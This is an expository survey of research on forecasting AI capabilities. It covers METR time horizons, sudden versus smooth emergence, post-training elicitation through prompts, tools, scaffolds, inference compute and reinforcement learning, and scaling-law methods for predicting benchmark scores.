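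METR's repeated runs show how much tasks of similar length differ in difficulty for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, all six would have had the same result on only 3% of the tasks. A 50% success rate is therefore largely a mixture of tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, and the model may go from failing an individual task to succeeding at it more abruptly than its average success rate changes.

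Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. In four experiments with two reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same first steps. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read. So a forecast based on short tasks can be too optimistic about long ones, even if the agent's reliability on short tasks is known exactly.

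The time-horizon scale can also exaggerate progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may partly explain the large early jumps on METR's chart.

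The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. The individual estimates could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The values are less certain to apply outside the test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the projections are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most real work, which often depends on other people and on knowledge of the project. Naam's comparison uses projections rather than METR's own measurements, but converting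 benchmark scores to horizons is unlikely to explain a gap that large on its own.

### If only the finished job counts

Suppose an agent has to carry out 50 steps to move a company's website to a new server. If it gets 45 of them right, it scores 90% with partial credit, but the website is still down. The company needs the whole move to succeed, which is what an all-or-nothing score measures. When that score rises from 0.5% to 60%, the agent goes from useless to possibly worth using, even if the partial-credit score barely changes.

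Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes this reply to the mirage view and adds that researchers may be choosing their smooth measures after the jump, when they already know what to look for. This seems right, and it limits what Schaeffer and his co-authors can claim. They showed that a smooth measure often exists, but it helps a forecaster only if someone thinks of it in advance.

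However, a jump with real consequences can still be predictable. Anyone who knew the success rate per step and the number of steps could have calculated when the website job would become feasible. But the calculation magnifies small errors. If one forecaster estimates the success rate per step at 98.5% and another at 99.5%, they might think they agree, but their estimates imply success rates of 0.05% and 8% on a 500-step task.

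The harsh score can also make consequences seem further away than they are. An agent that succeeds 0.5% of the time has a 99.3% chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts. The owner of a website can't put up with 999 failed moves. But someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer loses only computing time when an attempt fails, and can easily see when one has worked. The ability becomes useful to them long before the average score rises sharply. How suddenly an ability starts to matter therefore depends on the consequences of failure as well as on the model.

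### Abrupt changes inside a model

Some skills seem to arrive abruptly, even on a smooth measure. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed an explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). In their theory, knowledge comes in separate pieces that a model either has or lacks, and the model learns the most frequently useful pieces first.

Suppose the second most useful piece is needed a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and in general the kth 1/k² as often. After a model has learned the first n pieces, the missing ones together are needed about 1/n as often as the first. Learning ten times as many pieces cuts the remaining error to about a tenth, producing the kind of smooth curve that scaling laws describe. The thousandth piece matters for only about one prediction in 1.6 million, so learning it would not visibly change the curve. The theory fits the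 finding by Wang, Yang and colleagues that the loss on individual tokens drops at different times. It also implies that a forecaster could predict the order in which skills appear from how often the training text requires them, if anyone could list the skills.

Another explanation comes from percolation theory, which physicists developed to study things like water seeping through porous rock. If you draw many dots and add lines between random pairs, all the connected groups stay tiny as long as each dot has fewer than one line on average. Above that point, one group grows quickly as the average rises. It contains 18% of the dots at an average of 1.1 lines per dot, 58% at 1.5 and 80% at 2.

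Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024). They trained small models on an artificial language in which objects have properties. The dots stand for objects and properties, and a line connects an object to a property if the training text has shown them together. Once enough of them are connected, a model could in principle work out combinations it has never seen. In the experiments, performance on narrow tasks suddenly began to improve once a model had learned the general rules of the language, and the theory predicted how this point moved when the researchers changed the data. This account is closer than the others to the claim that general abilities unlock specific ones. Arora and Goyal's skill graph also has dots and lines, but it predicts gradual growth.

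Chance also plays a part. A number called the seed determines the random parameters with which training starts. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. In one task, a model saw a sequence of numbers, followed by the same sequence with the last number missing, and had to supply that number. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models learned to do this. At smaller sizes, only some seeds produced a model that could. Larger models also tended to learn the task earlier in training.

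The probability that a model gave to the correct number stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain this jump, because probability is a continuous measure. The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that control which earlier tokens feed into a prediction. The heads had drawn on all the earlier tokens about equally, but after the jump some drew on the previous token and others on the token to be copied. When the researchers inserted the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, it could do most of what the later version could.

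A second experiment suggests why this takes so long. The researchers trained a small model to predict a row of 16 bits, each of which depended on three bits of the row before. Its loss stayed level for long periods and dropped sharply each time it learned which three bits mattered for one position. When they gave it a strong hint about which bits mattered, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. Finding relevant bits lowers the loss only when the model has found nearly all of them, so it gets little guidance until then.

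*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports similar results for published Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. To avoid training many models from scratch, the researchers randomised each model's upper layer 80 times for every mixture of training data and then trained the model further. The scores formed separate clusters of good and bad models instead of spreading around an average, even when performance was measured on a continuous scale.

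This affects how to read the original evidence, because developers rarely train several large models that differ only in their seed. Suppose 30% of runs at a small size gain a skill, and 90% at a larger size. With one run at each size, there is a 63% chance that the small model lacks the skill and the large one has it, which meets Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence even though the probability of gaining the skill has only tripled. At best, researchers could use tests on smaller models to estimate these probabilities, but not to predict whether the next run will gain the skill.

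The leading models are far larger than any in these experiments, and all of them can surely complete a repeated sequence. Chance would matter only for skills they can barely learn, but those are also the skills most likely to surprise their developers.

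## Abilities drawn out after training by tools, prompts and computing time

A model's abilities can grow after its developer finishes training it. Users find better prompts, connect it to new software or give it longer to work, and it succeeds at tasks it used to fail. Researchers call this elicitation. It also includes light further training, which costs very little compared with the original training. People outside the developer often discover new methods, and may do so long after the developer has tested the model.

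### What each method needs from the model

Prompting is the cheapest method. A user can put a few solved examples before the question, or ask the model to reason step by step. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed such methods in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They found that solved examples did little for small models and that step-by-step reasoning usually helped larger models more. A model has to work out the task from the examples to benefit from them, and step-by-step reasoning doesn't help if the model gets many steps wrong, because a single mistake can spoil the answer.

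A model's ability to use tools depends on how well it follows instructions and writes code. A calculator can give a model perfect arithmetic only if the model recognises when it needs a calculation, writes the request in the exact form the calculator accepts and uses the result correctly. A model that can read documentation and write code can also operate tools that didn't exist during its training. Davidson and colleagues describe a system built on GPT-4 that searched the documentation for laboratory equipment, wrote code for a liquid-handling robot and synthesised several substances. A developer who wanted only to make a model better at programming might therefore also make it more useful in a laboratory.

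Agent software, which researchers often call a scaffold, lets a model act in steps. It gives the model a task, carries out the action the model chooses, returns the result and prompts it for the next action. The model still has to follow a plan, detect failed actions and recover from them. In one set of tests from 2023, agents could find a password in a computer's files, but none could set up a Bitcoin wallet.

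A little further training works when a model already has most of the knowledge a task needs. Researchers used 6,209 human demonstrations to teach GPT-3 to answer questions with a web browser, which took about 0.01% of the computing power of its pretraining. That was too few examples to teach it to understand web pages, so it must have relied on what it had already learned.

Extra computing time lets a model write out longer reasoning, test ideas and try again. This helps only if the model can detect when an approach is failing. Otherwise, it will use the time to repeat the same mistake.

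When many copies of a model attempt the same task, each copy can be less reliable, because one success can be enough if it can be identified. Automatic tests can pick out the one working program among 100, but somebody would have to read 100 legal opinions to find the one that is sound. Copies can also divide up a large job, which requires the ability to plan the work and combine the results.

### An early measure of the gains

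Davidson and colleagues compared methods that help on different tests by expressing each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which the computing power used to train a model would have to increase for the model to reach the same score without the method.

Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. Its pretraining took about 1.5 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, and learning to use the tools added about 0.1%. It beat GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10^23 operations to train, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. By this comparison, the tools improved Toolformer's results on those tests at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training computation would have.

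That estimate of the gain is probably too high. The definition assumes that developers use computing power as efficiently as possible, but GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and about 20 later proved best. By the corrected scaling formula, a model with 40 billion parameters trained on 800 billion tokens would match GPT-3's loss with about 60% of the computing power, which lowers the gain to about 13.

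Most methods in the review improved performance as much as using over 5 times the training compute would, and some as much as using over 20 times, but a method could help a great deal on one test and not at all on another. Toolformer was hardly better at translation, even though it had a translation tool. Training a model to follow instructions improved its instruction following as much as using over 3,900 times the training compute would, but didn't improve its results on many other language tests. The further training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the computing for GPT-4's training cost about $50 million, so 0.1% would be $50,000, which a small company could afford.

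These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because developers train models to reason in steps and use tools before release, which probably leaves less for users to add. The measure also can't cover some of the most surprising gains. For example, a language model without a robot can't synthesise a chemical no matter how long it is pretrained, so C′ doesn't exist.

### How scores rise with computing time

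*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested six models from 2025 and 2026 with much larger token budgets than testers usually allow. A token budget covers everything the model reads and writes during one attempt at a task.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Largest budget | Average gain in points |
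|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The budget for SWE-Bench Pro less than doubled, so its small gain may only mean that testers already allow plenty of time. HealthBench is stronger evidence that a larger budget doesn't always help, since a 625-fold increase made almost no difference. This may be because the questions depend on medical knowledge, which a model without tools can't acquire by thinking for longer.

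The scoring was generous, since a model could submit up to 999 answers to a question and succeeded if any was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points when the model was told after each one whether it was correct, but only 9 when it wasn't. Such feedback is often available in programming, where the program can be run, but usually not in history.

Newer models made better use of long attempts. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. Splitting the largest budget among ten separate attempts raised average success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but the three newest models did better on FrontierMath with a single long attempt. The FrontierMath results cover only 12 problems, so they are weak evidence on their own. If the pattern holds, a developer that tests every new model with the same budget will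 miss more and more of what its models can do.

More computing time doesn't give an agent a new idea, though. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined agents that train other models. When trying to raise a model's score in school arithmetic, the agents made about 90% of their progress with the first half of their tokens, and the remaining 11 million or so added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks that required a new strategy, the agents spent most of their extra tokens refining the one they had started with.

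### How much agent software adds

The results for agent software are less consistent. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three kinds of agent software on questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's score differed by 28 points between the best and worst software. Among the three Claude models, the strongest gained the most from better software, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on it.

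The software's structure may not explain all of this gap, because the simplest version, which did worst on these questions, also had different tools from the other two. The 28-point gap excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault, and counting those as failures halves it to 14 points. Counting them is unfair to the other two versions, since the fault mostly affected them, but excluding them could overstate those versions' performance if the fault spoiled long, difficult attempts more often.

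Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the agent software alters scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that success rates differed by no more than 8 points between programs, although one program could use 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither Claude Opus 4.5 nor GPT-5 had a significantly longer time horizon with its developer's own agent software than with METR's general-purpose software. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus barely changed the result.

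These findings are compatible if agent software helps most when it supplies something the model lacks, such as a suitable tool, and helps little when it only rearranges steps the model can already do. If so, a model that gains nothing from today's best agent software could still gain a new ability from a tool released next year.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards might create new abilities or only make existing ones reliable. Researchers test this by measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, before and after training.

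Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems, and training produces a model that always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60 and the base model solves 2 on average. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 99 and the trained model still solves 60. Training has made the model far more useful without enabling it to solve any problem the base model couldn't.

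Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, coding and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On a benchmark called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 school arithmetic problems it rarely solved, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that the base model limits what such training can achieve. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised its success rate at every number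 of attempts.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, showed that changing a few tokens may be enough to produce most of the gain from reinforcement learning. The training raised a small Qwen model's success on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. Replacing these tokens, about 4% of the total, raised the original model's success to 18.4%. Making it begin with the word "Alright" was enough to raise success to 13.2%. However, the later tokens mattered more than the opening, and no simple rule the team tried could replace them. Forcing the model to write "Wait" at certain points lowered success to 4.5%. Without the trained model, a tester would not have known which tokens to change.

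One reply to Yue and colleagues is that pass@k counts right answers reached through wrong reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and concludes that training encourages correct reasoning. The objection is fair for mathematics, where Yue and colleagues checked only a few dozen problems by hand. But they found the same pattern in coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

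Other researchers looked for tasks that a model could not do before training. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots by their coloured tape, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all 100 test puzzles with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, because there were no successes to reward. The team first rewarded programs for each test case they passed, then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps, fewer than 1% of the programs worked, and then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

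This result is strong evidence against a fixed limit. After 12,800 failures, the model's initial success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000, so testers would have had little chance of seeing the ability beforehand. But the researchers were trying to produce this ability and trained the model on 742 puzzles of the same kind, so the result doesn't show that training creates abilities nobody intended.

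Problem difficulty may explain why the studies disagree. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained small models from scratch on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning made the models more reliable on such problems but didn't raise the share they could solve in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations did raise that share on harder problems, including some with 15 to 20. The mathematics and coding problems in the study by Yue and colleagues were probably more like the ones the small models already knew from pretraining, since pretraining text contains so much of both.

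The evidence for agents is weaker. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions that need two searches, the second based on the result of the first. With 64 attempts at each question, the trained model solved 81 of 100, compared with 77 before training, having gained five and lost one. Zhai and colleagues call this a genuine expansion. But on mathematics, which the training left out, the model gained three problems and lost three, so chance could account for much of the difference on the search questions.

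### What testers could find before release

Testers could find a latent ability by having the model attempt a task many times and checking the results automatically, but this may be impractical. If the model succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts, and each attempt takes a million tokens, testers would need about 10 billion tokens to expect one success. Testers must also have thought to test that task. Lightly training the model on a dangerous task could test for the ability with less computing, since a latent ability should become reliable quickly.

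If later training creates an ability, no number of attempts with the earlier model will reveal it. Developers do most of their reinforcement learning before release, so tests of the finished model can still find abilities it created. Training after release poses a greater difficulty. Any user can try a new prompt or tool, but further training requires access to the model's parameters or to a service that offers such training. Developers that publish their models' parameters therefore have the least control over which abilities other people add.

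Testers may get some warning even of a created ability. The models that learned to solve longer arithmetic problems could already solve shorter ones. The puzzle-solving model must have passed some test cases before it could solve a whole puzzle, or the partial rewards would have had nothing to reinforce. Testers who recorded partial success would have seen that the model was progressing, but not that it was about to master the puzzles.

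## Predicting a specific ability from general measures

To predict how a model will perform before training it, developers train small models, measure them and extrapolate. This works fairly well for loss, and researchers have spent several years trying to make it work for scores on particular tests.

### From computing power to loss, and from loss to score

The usual method has two steps. Developers predict a larger model's loss from its size and training text, then convert that loss into a test score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, did this for eight multiple-choice tests. Instead of the loss on general text, they used task loss, which measures how improbable a model finds the text of the correct answers. They fitted two curves for each test:

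L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

score = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

The task loss L follows a formula of the same form as Hoffmann and colleagues', where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The score follows an S-shaped curve as the loss changes. A model with a high loss scores b, the level of guessing, and the score rises by up to a as the loss falls. L₀ is the loss halfway up the rise, and k is its steepness.

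Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose model size and training text grow together, so that loss L depends only on computing power C, and the small models' losses fit L = 0.8 + 0.6/C^0.3. Each test question has four options, and the scores fit 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^(10(L − 0.95))).

| Computing power | Task loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 26% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 39% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 62% |
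| 1,000 (forecast) | 0.88 | 76% |

If the large model's loss is 0.05 higher than forecast, its score will be 67%, nine points below the forecast. The same error for the smallest model would change its score by less than half a point, because that model is on the flat part of the curve. A loss forecast can therefore be close to the actual loss and still give a poor score forecast where the ability is changing fastest.

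Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion. The small models together took less than 1% of the computing power of the two large ones. The forecasts were within two points on four of the eight tests, and about four points out on average. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the errors, as a percentage of the true value, included these:

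| Test | Loss forecast | Score, given the true loss | Full forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam in 57 subjects) | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |

The two errors added up on ARC-Challenge but partly cancelled on Social IQa, so an accurate final forecast doesn't prove that both curves were right.

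The choice of loss also mattered. Using the loss on ordinary web text cut the ARC-Challenge error to 1.4% but made the MMLU forecast worse. Nobody can choose the better measure for each test by comparing these errors until the large model exists. However, fluctuation in a small model's loss towards the end of its training was a useful warning sign, because tests with more of it tended to have larger forecast errors.

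The results probably make the method look slightly better than it is, because the team left out two tests that looked too noisy. They also scored models on the full text of each option rather than its letter. Models can't reliably answer with a letter until they have several billion parameters, so it would have been hard to predict that ability from the small models' results.

### Why the wrong answers matter

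Rylan Schaeffer had earlier argued that many sudden jumps were a mirage. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) attributed the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the incorrect answer options.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 40% to the right answer to a question with four options. If it gives 20% to each of the other three, it answers correctly, but if it gives 50% to one of them, it answers wrongly. Even a perfect forecast of the right answer's probability would therefore not be enough to predict whether the model answers correctly.

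More training can even turn a right answer into a wrong one. Asked to choose the capital of Australia from a list, a small model might give "Canberra" a probability of 1% and "Sydney" 0.5%, with the rest spread over words that aren't among the options. A larger model that has learned the answer should be an Australian city might give Canberra 10% and Sydney 15%. The larger model gets the question wrong because it ranks Sydney first, even though it gives the right answer ten times the probability that the small model did.

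Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks and measured how closely the score on each question correlated with computing power. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log-probability of the right answer. That share fell to about 40% when they used the right answer's probability relative to the other options, and it fell further when they marked answers right or wrong. The Brier score, which gives partial credit, did not restore the correlation.

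They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option as well. In their data, the probabilities of right and wrong answers usually rose together, but for a given probability of the right answer, the probabilities of wrong ones could differ by several orders of magnitude. Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss that takes wrong answers into account, which improved some forecasts but raised the forecast error for MMLU from 1.3% to 18.3%. The explanation seems right, but using it to improve forecasts reliably is harder. This explanation also applies only to tests with a fixed set of options. For tasks such as writing a working program, the number of steps that must all succeed is likely to matter more.

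### How many tests follow a smooth curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough to fit a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated widely, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose sharply.

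That is a poor record for a method meant to work on any task, but the figure depends on the experiments as well as the tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores went up and down in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which gave the models more answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because the models tested covered too narrow a range of losses. On a reading comprehension test, the researchers' choice of text for measuring loss affected which of two training datasets looked better.

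Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques may overcome these problems. *Small-Scale Experiments*, a later paper also led by Lourie, identifies one such technique, which is to try many combinations of hyperparameters at each model size. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step. When the team tried only 4 or 16 combinations at each size, they couldn't find a scaling law for loss. With 256, they found an accurate one, starting from models with only 4 million parameters. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so badly tuned small models may account for some of the irregular results in earlier work.

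Careful tuning doesn't make long extrapolations reliable, though. The team made several independent estimates of the same scaling law, each from 128 training runs. The estimates agreed near the model sizes tested but diverged at larger ones, mainly because results from small models provide little information about the lowest loss a very large model could reach.

### Predicting the score directly

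If two steps can compound errors, developers might do better with one. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted scores straight to the computing power C used in training:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the score, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. If α is 0.3, ten times the computing power halves the left-hand side, and successive tenfold increases raise a score of 4% to 20%, 45%, 67% and 82%. The formula has only two constants, but it produces the slow start, rapid middle and slow finish that real scores often show.

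The Apple team ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested the models on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the formula to the smaller training runs and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. The formula's average error was about 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. The two-step curves often fitted the small models more closely but still gave worse predictions. The direct formula's errors on individual benchmarks ranged from half a point to 5.6 points, with the largest on school arithmetic problems. An extended version also predicted how often a model would solve a coding problem at least once in several attempts, with an average error of 2.8 points.

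Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they predicted scores in one step, their predictions were off by more than 30 points. But their large models used about 80 and 200 times as much computing power as their largest small model, so they had to extrapolate much further. Krajewski and colleagues also kept the ratio of training text to model size fixed for their main formula, and excluded results less than five points above guessing. Their result is good evidence that a score that has started to rise will follow its curve for a while, but it doesn't help predict scores that haven't started to rise.

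For the forecast to hold, the training text must also stay the same. When the team trained models only on general web text, scores on everyday questions still followed smooth curves, but scores on code and mathematics stayed near zero. A forecast based only on computing power would not have predicted those low scores.

Much longer extrapolations have sometimes worked. Before training GPT-4, OpenAI predicted its average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, although results on individual problems didn't always improve with scale. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network trained on scores from many published training runs. The network predicted scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0%, compared with 3.6% for S-shaped curves, but it still needs earlier scores on the task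 it is predicting.

Most of these methods, like the formula for loss, do not account for post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the score that developers can attain after post-training, given the amount of pretraining. This score is more useful than an average for judging danger, because models pretrained with similar computing power score very differently, and an average would not show what the best post-training can achieve.

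### Better measures than general loss

Other researchers have looked for a measure that is as smooth as loss but closer to the ability in question. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave models written solutions to hard problems and recorded how well the models predicted each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the crucial step when given the steps before it, and a score of zero would not show this partial ability.

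Researchers combined 80 statistics, including how often a solution's next token was among a model's top five predictions, to rank 18 models on six tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. On held-out tests, the predicted rankings had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual scores, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on loss on web text. In a separate experiment, the researchers used early stages of training to predict scores at up to 18 times the computing power, with about half the error of other methods.

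This might help with difficult abilities, since it doesn't require any model under test to succeed. But it does require solutions, which three stronger models wrote in this case. The ranking method also had to learn from real scores on other tests which statistics to trust, because the best single statistic reached only 0.54.

Loss is a poor guide to ability when models learn from different text. *SuperValid* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by measuring loss on specially written passages. The researchers extracted the concepts behind 16 benchmarks in six areas, such as code generation and basic mathematics, and had a language model write new passages about them. Loss on these passages tracked average scores in each area across models from different developers, with a typical error of about four points. When the researchers changed the training text partway through a run, ordinary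 loss jumped relative to ability, but loss on the new passages didn't.

Most of these results show how well a curve fits existing models, and fitting those is easier than predicting future ones. Still, the results suggest that a forecaster may be able to use a good description of the subject instead of the exact test, at least for subjects that resemble the benchmarks the passages came from.

### Predicting one test from others

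All the methods so far require a developer's own training runs or access to a model's token probabilities. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used scores from published models instead. They collected results for 77 base models on standard benchmarks and reduced them by principal component analysis to three numbers per model, which together accounted for about 97% of the variation. The largest was roughly general ability, and the others gave more weight to reasoning and programming. They then assumed that

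score on a new task = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + c)

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's three numbers, σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI, and the other constants belong to the task. Within a family of models from one developer, each of the three numbers rises in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of computing power. Families differ in how much ability they get for the same computing power, which is why computing power alone predicts badly across developers.

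The team fitted the formula to weaker models and tested it on stronger ones. It predicted the rise on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Each rise had looked like a jump when there were only a few models, but data from dozens of models showed a steep, smooth curve. The team published its formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 new models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The predictions held up well. Kearns notes that formulas of this kind predict more accurately than those based on computing power or model size.

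Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's score on two agent benchmarks from the results of much weaker models, and found that programming ability was an especially good predictor on both. This supports the idea that a general ability contributes to a more specific one. But they held out so few models that a good match could be partly due to luck.

The formula requires the stronger model's scores on the standard benchmarks, which a developer has only once the model exists. To forecast an untrained model, the developer must first extrapolate its three numbers from computing power, which brings back an extra step and its errors. The method is more useful for a finished model when the task is expensive or dangerous to test.

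### Abilities still at chance level

A curve fitted to scores can't locate a rise that hasn't begun. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get information from models that are still guessing. Light training on a task, called fine-tuning, makes the ability appear in weaker models than prompting does, and more training examples make it appear in weaker models still. They described this with two formulas:

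score = B + A × max(T − L, 0)

T = c + k(log D)^α

L is the model's pretraining loss, T is the threshold loss below which its score starts to rise above the base level B, and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. The researchers fine-tuned saved versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on different numbers of examples and recorded how T changed. They then extrapolated down to the handful of examples in a prompt to estimate T for a model without fine-tuning.

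They checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on four tasks. The method gave warning before the computing power used for training had grown by a factor of:

- 4.3 for MMLU
- 3.9 for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems
- 2.3 for CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical
- 1.9 for CommonsenseQA

A prediction counted as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true threshold loss. That is generous. By the corrected scaling formula, models with 3 and 13 billion parameters trained on the same text differ in loss by about 0.1, so a barely successful prediction could be wrong by about as much computing power as the warning covered. (The formula comes from other models, so this is only a rough guide, and many of the predictions were much closer than 0.1.)

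Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for a harder test, the programming benchmark APPS. All three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 solved under 0.2% of its problems in a single attempt. The method predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this, because Meta didn't train a Llama 2 model of that size.

The method requires training examples for the task, and the most informative sets contained a few hundred. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may be less informative about agents, which have to combine many skills. It is still the only method here designed for a test on which every available model scores at chance, and it can give useful warning of abilities that appear with two to four times the computing power.

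### What the ECI predicts

Developers rarely publish the details of their training runs, so outsiders often have to forecast from general indices. Ho and colleagues tested how well the capability number behind the ECI predicts METR's time horizon. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models with both figures and checked it on the rest. The relationship explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon:

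time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

C is on the original scale, where the early GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. For these two models, the formula gives time horizons of about 4 minutes and 3 hours, close to METR's later figures of 3.5 minutes and 3.5 hours.

Almost any two measures would correlate fairly well across models released years apart. A single test of graduate-level science explained 75% of the variation in METR's time horizons, and the median benchmark explained 62%. Surprisingly, SWE-bench Verified predicted the horizons less well than guessing their average, although both it and METR's tasks are largely about software. This may be partly because few models had both results. A general index also averages out the effect of one developer's special effort on one test.

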